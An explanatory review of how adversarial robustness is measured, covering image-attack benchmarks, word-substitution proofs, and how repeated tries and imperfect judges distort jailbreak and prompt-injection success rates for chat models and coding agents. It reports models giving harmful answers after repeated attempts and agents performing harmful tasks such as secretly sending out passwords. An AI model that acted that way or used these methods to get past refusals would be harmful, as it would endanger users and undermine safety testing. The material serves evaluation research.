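Here c is 1, ε₀ is 5 and each area equals the average number of words. Each attack scores (5 − 3.5) / (5 − 3) = 75%, but together they reach 100% because they do well on different texts.

AttackBench tested 102 implementations of attacks on nine image classifiers, allowing each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. No attack scored 100% on average, and some did much better on one model than on another. When the size of a change was measured by the number of values altered, an attack called PDPGD scored 58.5% on a network with a certified defence but only 14.5% on one trained to resist unfamiliar attacks. Comparing these two networks with PDPGD alone would make the second look much more robust than it is. Another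 attack, σ-zero, scored at least 96.7% on all five CIFAR-10 networks, so it would be a much safer choice.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues list three inconsistencies that make published tests hard to trust. Researchers use different models and measures of success, rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and allow some attacks more computation than others. Rewriting an attack can greatly change how well it performs. On CIFAR-10, with size measured as the sum of all changes, the original version of an attack called APGD had an average AOI of 90.9%, while the version in a library called ART had 26%.

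AttackBench traced the difference to one setting. ART's version starts the search from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller changes. The original code can also do worse than a library's version. On ImageNet, with size measured as straight-line distance, it scored 36.2%, compared with 95.9% for a version in another library, apparently because the two used different measures of the model's error. If two papers test two models with different versions of the same attack, the difference between their results may have little to do with the models.

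AutoAttack is much more consistent, but it still misses more adversarial examples on some models than on others. Scionis and colleagues compared it with combinations of attacks built by repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack raised the AOI most per pass. At the usual ℓ2 limit, AutoAttack left one ImageNet model with 20.3% accuracy, while the largest combination left it with 15.5%. Both left the CIFAR-10 model C11 with 77.1%.

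This is enough to reverse close rankings. Under AutoAttack, C4 had 70.9% accuracy and C5 had 70.3%, but under the largest combination C4 had 70.1% and C5 had 70.4%. These gaps are six and three images out of 1,000, so neither test gives a good reason to prefer either model.

### When it is safe to stop searching

More searching can find a smaller successful change but can't undo one already found. If researchers keep the best result for each input, a model's robustness curve therefore can't rise as they search longer. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. Suppose a developer has tested an established model with 12,000 passes per image and a new candidate with only 4,000. If the candidate's curve is already lower everywhere, the developer can reject it, since another 8,000 passes can't raise the curve. If the candidate's curve is higher, the developer can't accept it yet, because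 more searching might lower the curve.

In the earlier comparison, for example, C9 had 36.0% accuracy after 4,000 passes and C6 had 66.7% after 12,000, both at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

The rule assumes that the established model's curve has almost stopped falling. Suppose its measured accuracy is 60% and the candidate's is 50%. If a better attack could lower the established model's accuracy to 45%, the developer might have rejected the more robust model. Extra passes with the same attacks might not reveal this. Every attack in Scionis and colleagues' pool follows gradients, and they warn that the pool can't faithfully test models whose gradients are misleading or unavailable.

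Such a mistake is unlikely for C6 and C9. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, and it left C6 with 66.5% accuracy, almost the same figure. When the gap is smaller, the developer needs a guarantee that the established model's accuracy can't fall below the candidate's.

### Guarantees for word substitutions

The exhaustive tests by Yang and colleagues provide such a guarantee for word substitutions. If an attack fools a model with five replacements and an exhaustive test rules out errors with up to three, the smallest change that fools the model is four or five words. When two models' ranges for a text don't overlap, a better search can't reverse their order, as long as the permitted replacements stay the same.

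A text with n words and at most v alternatives for each has at most C(n, r) × v^r versions with exactly r words replaced, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r words. For a fixed r, this limit grows as a power of the text's length rather than exponentially. Yang and colleagues can also use gradients to test the most sensitive words first. Doing so finds errors sooner but doesn't shorten a proof, which has to cover every combination.

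The next table extends the earlier IMDB comparison of BERT and the BiLSTM to the shorter texts of MR and SNLI. It gives the share of texts on which no permitted combination caused an error.

| Words replaced, at most | MR, BiLSTM | MR, BERT | SNLI, BiLSTM | SNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 80.0% | 43.1% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 42.0% | 60.0% | 23.1% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 43.5% | 17.5% | 7.6% |
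| 4 | 22.0% | 32.5% | 15.4% | 6.4% |

At every limit, BERT is more robust on MR and the BiLSTM is more robust on SNLI. A weak search can't explain these differences, and with about 200 texts per figure, most of them are too large to be chance.

The main practical limit is time. For BERT on IMDB, proving that a review withstood every three-word change took an average of 6,448 seconds (about an hour and three-quarters). Finding an error, when there was one, took eight seconds. Yang and colleagues give no IMDB results for four words because the proofs took too long.

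The guarantee also covers only the listed replacements. Yang and colleagues allowed five per word, taken from HowNet and filtered by embedding similarity. The proof doesn't cover attacks that use a sixth synonym, a typo or an extra word. The list may contain poor synonyms, in which case some of the failures aren't real errors.

Faster methods can cover changes to every word at once. One family calculates the range of outputs the network could give for any point in a region around the permitted words' embeddings. Yang and colleagues note that this can fail to certify a safe text, because a point that fools the network may not correspond to any real word. Ranking two models by guaranteed accuracy alone can therefore mislead, since a low figure may reflect a weak proof rather than a weak model. After-attack accuracy can err in the other direction, because a weak search can leave it too high.

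### Counting the changes that succeed

Even when the smallest perturbation is known exactly, it describes only the easiest way to fool a model. Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defence that removes 99% of the dangerous changes around every image. Each image would still have some dangerous changes left, so accuracy against a perfect attack would be 0%, the same as with no defence. They argue that such a defence could still help where changes are hard to make, or when combined with one that removes other dangerous changes.

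On SNLI, BERT did better than the BiLSTM when Yang and colleagues tried random permitted combinations, which could change two words in a typical eight-word sentence. Yet the proofs show that BERT had at least one successful two-word change on more of the texts than the BiLSTM did. Part of BERT's lead in the random search may come from its higher clean accuracy, which was 90.5% against the BiLSTM's 84.4%.

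Images have far too many possible changes to count, and random sampling would almost never hit a successful one. Olivier and Raj instead measure how much freedom an attack needs to find one, which they call adversarial sparsity. For the ℓ∞ norm, they proceed as follows:

1. Move every colour value up or down by the full limit, choosing each direction at random.
2. Let an attack alter only m of these choices, in a random order of positions.
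3. Find the smallest m at which the attack fools the model, and average it over 100 random starts.

A higher average means that successful changes are rarer. If they are scattered evenly, each extra unit of sparsity means roughly half as many of them, but this relationship doesn't hold if they are clustered.

On CIFAR-10, an undefended network had a sparsity of 56.8. Compressing images as JPEG files before classification raised it to 80.9, although a strong attack still reduced accuracy to 0%. Another simple defence, feature squeezing, raised it only to 60.1. Olivier and Raj conclude that JPEG compression, which researchers usually dismiss as broken, removes some dangerous changes. But none of the simple defences they tested raised sparsity under ℓ2.

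Strong models often rank differently by sparsity than by accuracy. One adversarially trained network had 47.2% accuracy under attack and a sparsity of 277, while a larger one had 65.8% and 202. Olivier and Raj calculate sparsity only for images on which the attack succeeds, so when a model becomes fully robust on the easier images, only the hardest ones remain in its average. The first network's higher sparsity therefore doesn't show that it has fewer weaknesses overall. A fair comparison would have to use the same images for both models and assign the maximum sparsity to any image on which a model is fully robust, an option that Olivier and Raj mention.

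Sparsity also depends on the search, because an attack has to find a successful change within each restricted set. If JPEG compression makes the attack less effective, it raises the measured sparsity even if it removes no dangerous changes. Olivier and Raj reduce this risk by using a version of JPEG compression that gradients can pass through, but their figures are still upper bounds.

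## What a success rate estimates when the attacker can try again

Someone who wants a harmful answer from a chat model can rewrite the whole request to get it, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of how hard the model is to break. The main limit on the attacker is the number of tries. Researchers can cap queries to a text classifier too, but an ordinary classifier gives the same text the same label every time. Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request and then comply when it gets the same request again.

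Each request has a probability of succeeding on each try rather than a fixed outcome. The published success rate depends on these probabilities, the number of tries and the judge, which is the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful. Two equally safe models can get different rates if researchers allow more tries against one of them, or if the judge makes different mistakes on their answers.

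### What the rate is an estimate of

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) likens attack success rates to survival rates in a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one, researchers use those figures to estimate survival in a wider population. Comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on the other would be invalid, however many patients took part.

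A success rate estimates a quantity in a population of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing two rates. The first is conceptual coherence: it must make sense to compare the two population quantities. The second is measurement validity: the measured rates must be good estimates of those quantities. A significance test accounts for chance variation, but it can't fix a comparison that fails either condition.

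To define an attack success rate, researchers need a threat model that specifies the attacker's knowledge and limits, which answers count as harmful, and which population the test requests come from. They also need to state how they combine several tries. Papers use the term both for the probability that a single try gets a harmful answer to a request drawn from that population and for the probability that at least one of K tries does.

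The choice of requests can also make a rate invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps. They checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. Answering harmless questions raises a model's attack success rate on such a set without making the model less safe, much as a classifier can be right to change its label when an attack changes a text's meaning.

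### One try against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known paper on Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, makes a comparison that fails the coherence condition. The paper reported success rates of 89% for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. For GCG, the researchers generated one answer per request after the attack finished its search. For their own attack, they generated 392 answers per request and used a scoring program to pick the one to judge. The 89% is therefore close to the share of requests with at least one success in 392 tries.

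Suppose each try on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Then:

probability of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. An attack that works once in a hundred tries could therefore have a far higher published rate than one that works on 31% of requests at the first try. The paper's figures don't show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 tries, using the versions of each request it produces during its search.

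Repeating a request can raise the success rate a lot, even without an attack. In one study, 160 unaltered requests were each sent 50 times to a smaller Llama 2 model, using a setting that makes its answers unusually random, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% with one answer per request, and 88% for its best attack with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of an attack's apparent advantage over plain requests may come from the extra tries.

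### Why two models can change places

The number of tries can also change which of two models looks more robust. Suppose Model A fails on each request with probability 0.05 per try. Model B fails on a fifth of the requests with probability 0.5 per try and never fails on the rest. The table shows the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Tries | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
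|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| Model B | 10.0% | 15.0% | 18.8% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Model A looks twice as robust as Model B when the attacker has one try, but Model B looks more robust when the attacker has five or more. With fifty tries, an attacker can get Model A to give a harmful answer to nearly every request, while four-fifths of the requests never work on Model B.

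Which model is safer also depends on the kind of harm. If an attacker makes all fifty tries on every request, Model A gives an average of 2.5 harmful answers per request and Model B gives 5. Model A would be safer if each harmful answer does further damage, as with abusive messages. If one answer is enough to do the damage, as with instructions for a crime, Model B is safer against anyone who can try at least five times.

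A model's average success rate for one try isn't enough to calculate its rate for fifty. Model B's average is 10%, and putting p = 0.1 into the formula gives 99.5% for fifty tries, but the true figure is 20%. Applying the formula to the average overestimates the rate whenever the probability varies between requests.

Published results suggest this variation is large. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, against hidden instructions planted in its input. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula, applied to 4.7%, would give 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred.

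The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a similar pattern with an agent, a chat model that carries out tasks using software tools. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate on five malicious tasks rose from 57% to 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries.

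Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why the average success rate rises so slowly. For any one request, the probability that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. But the easy requests succeed early, and the ones that remain mostly have a very small probability of success on each try. If the per-try probabilities of all requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, an average of 1 / (K + 1) of the requests will still not have succeeded after K tries. After ten tries, that is 9.1% of requests, compared with 0.1% if every request had a probability of 0.5.

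Models differ in how many requests are very hard for an attacker to get through. In data on 159 harmful requests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the success rate rose much faster with repeated tries against Llama 3 8B than against the Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models. Every request succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the permitted number of tries, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

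### A reversal between two coding agents

In *V³AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents four times on each of 212 risky tasks, such as installing software that secretly sends out passwords. Programs checked whether the harm had happened, so the results don't depend on a judge's reading of the answers. In the table below, a case is one task in one harness, the software through which the model acts. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts.

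| Model | Harm in one run | Harm in at least one of four runs | No harmful runs | One to three harmful runs | Four harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.9% | 67.4% | 32.6% | 15.2% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 59.0% | 73.8% | 26.2% | 29.7% | 44.1% |

Qwen3.7-Max is very slightly safer in a single run, but GPT-5.5 is safer over four runs. In most cases, GPT-5.5 caused harm either every time or never, so repeating the task made less difference. Qwen3.7-Max's results varied between runs in almost twice the share of cases, and each of those cases counts as a failure after four runs.

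The 0.9-point gap for one run is too small to rank the models, since GPT-5.5's own rate varied by about as much between rounds of runs. The 6.4-point gap for four runs is more substantial, but the two models' cases weren't identical. Feng, Xiong and colleagues counted a task only if the model had completed a harmless version of it in all four runs, and they tested Qwen3.7-Max in five harnesses and GPT-5.5 in four. These differences could explain part of the reversal.

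Across all the models, the share of cases with harm in at least one run rose from 46.0% for one run to 55.0% for four. If every case had the same 46% chance of harm in each independent run, the share for four runs would be 91.5%.

### Matching or predicting the number of tries

Researchers can convert a result to a smaller number of tries if they have recorded every outcome. Suppose s of n tries on a request succeeded. The probability that a random selection of m of those tries includes at least one success is:

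1 − C(n − s, m) / C(n, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m tries from n. If one of four tries succeeded, the probability for two tries is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Averaging over the requests gives the success rate for m tries. Two studies that made 10 and 100 tries per request could therefore compare their models at any number up to 10. This doesn't work if the studies published only totals or stopped at the first success.

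Predicting a larger number of tries requires an assumption about the hard requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the results of n tries per request and predict the rate for N tries:

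rate for N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − rate for n tries) × (n / N)^a

The fitted number a is smaller when more requests have probabilities close to zero. Suppose attacks on two models both have a success rate of 60% after 100 tries, but a is 0.2 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. After 1,000 tries, the predicted rates are 75% for the first and 87% for the second.

A simpler method treats the share of successful tries on each request as its true probability. This underestimates the success rate after more tries because it assigns a probability of zero to any request that hasn't succeeded yet. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per try has a 61% chance of failing all of 100 tries, but less than a 1% chance of failing all of 1,000. On 159 requests, Feng, Liu and colleagues used 100 tries to predict the rate for 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points with their method and 12.04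 with the simpler one. They tested only two chat models, with three attacks and two judges.

Which of two models ranks as more robust can still depend on the attack, as it did with the query counts of He and colleagues. With 1,000 tries and the same judge, the attack ADV-LLM succeeded on 72% of requests against GPT-4.1-mini and 99% against Llama-3.1-8B, while Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 98% against GPT-4.1-mini and 93% against Llama-3.1-8B. ADV-LLM's developers had trained it against an earlier Llama model, which may explain why it did so well against Llama-3.1-8B.

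*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes the curve of success rate against number of tries as a property of the attack and the judge as well as the model. It recommends choosing the numbers of tries before the test and reporting the success rate at each, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with equal numbers of tries, the comparison can fail the validity condition because of the judge. Write α for the share of a model's answers that are truly harmful. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it also marks as harmful. With one answer per request:

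expected success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, both with α = 0.5. The judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The table includes the error rates that their figures imply.

| | True α | Judge's accuracy | TPR | FPR | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
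| System 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| System 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. Larger samples would only make it look more certain.

If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both systems, the gap between their expected rates would be (TPR − FPR) times the true gap. Mistakes of this kind make two models look more alike, but they don't reverse the order as long as TPR is greater than FPR. Researchers who know the error rates for each model can also correct for them:

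α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 for both systems above. To use it, researchers need a sample of reliably labelled answers from each model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers rarely report how well the judge performs on each model.

Changing the judge has reversed published rankings. In one set of results, an attack succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36%, respectively, under a judge built on ChatGPT.

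Changes in a judge's instructions usually matter less. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 differently worded sets of instructions. On average, two rankings disagreed about less than one of the 15 pairs of models, and the safest and least safe models kept their places almost every time. But in 83.6% of random resamples of the data, at least two sets of instructions disagreed on the order of two models in the middle, GLM and Sonnet.

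Repeated tries make false positives much more damaging. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% has a 39.5% chance of wrongly marking at least one of 50 independent answers as harmful. The measured attack success rate would then be about 40% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. If the judge's false positive rate were 0.1% on a second, equally safe model, that model's measured rate would be about 5%. Real mistakes aren't fully independent, since a judge may misclassify the same kind of answer every time. Still, checking a judge on single answers isn't enough when the test counts an attack as successful if any of 50 answers is judged harmful.

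### Three evaluators and three models

Nguyen and colleagues tested three small chat models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, on the same 50 harmful requests with eight attacks. They used three evaluators:

- **Keyword matching** counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- **A trained classifier** gives each answer a risk score and counts scores above 0.5.
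- **A rubric-based evaluator**, a larger Qwen3 model, checks whether the answer refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is.

The table shows success rates for two of the attacks, followed by averages over all eight, which are calculated from the published results.

| Attack and evaluator | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception, keywords | 48% | 78% | 72% |
| DeepInception, rubric | 30% | 32% | 50% |
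| PAIR, classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| PAIR, rubric | 8% | 34% | 20% |
| Average, keywords | 45% | 87% | 74% |
| Average, classifier | 15% | 28% | 18% |
| Average, rubric | 10% | 47% | 23% |

Under DeepInception, keyword matching makes Vicuna look weaker than Qwen3 by three requests out of 50, while the rubric makes Qwen3 look weaker by nine. Nguyen and colleagues ran no significance tests. A rough calculation that treats the two models' results as independent suggests that chance could easily explain the smaller difference and might explain the larger one. A better test would compare the models request by request.

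PAIR produces a larger disagreement. Llama 2 has the highest success rate of the three models according to the classifier and the lowest according to the rubric. But a separate program chose one of PAIR's multiple answers for the classifier, while the rubric-based evaluator scored every answer and kept the highest score. That difference may explain some of the disagreement, but it can't explain the reversal under DeepInception, which produced only one answer per request.

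On average, the models rank in the same order under all three evaluators, with Vicuna the easiest to break and Llama 2 the hardest. The evidence for a reversal is therefore limited to particular attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the overall ranking changes.

Keyword matching seems to be the least reliable of the three because an answer that doesn't refuse can still be useless to the attacker. For one attack, it counted 144 successes in 150 cases, while the rubric-based evaluator counted 4. The researchers read the 50 final answers that the selection program had chosen for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. But they hadn't checked the rubric-based evaluator against independent human labels, and its Qwen3 model was also used to help run some of the attacks.

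The number of tries also changes these results. With DeepInception, Vicuna's rate under the rubric rose from 32% with one answer per request to 66% with five. Comparing that 66% with Qwen3's one-answer rate of 50% would make Vicuna look weaker, although Qwen3 had the higher rate when both models gave one answer.

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 unaltered requests 100 times. The success rate had been 0% by all three evaluators with one answer per request. With 100 answers, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated the rate at about 42%. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

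With 50 requests, a rate of 50% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes. The researchers also ran the whole experiment only once. Still, the rise from 0% is too large to be chance, and the informal reading suggests that many of the successes were real. A single refusal was therefore poor evidence that Llama 2 would keep refusing. Qwen3 also scored 0% under the rubric when it answered each unaltered request once, but the researchers repeated the requests only on Llama 2, so the results don't show which model would keep refusing through more attempts.
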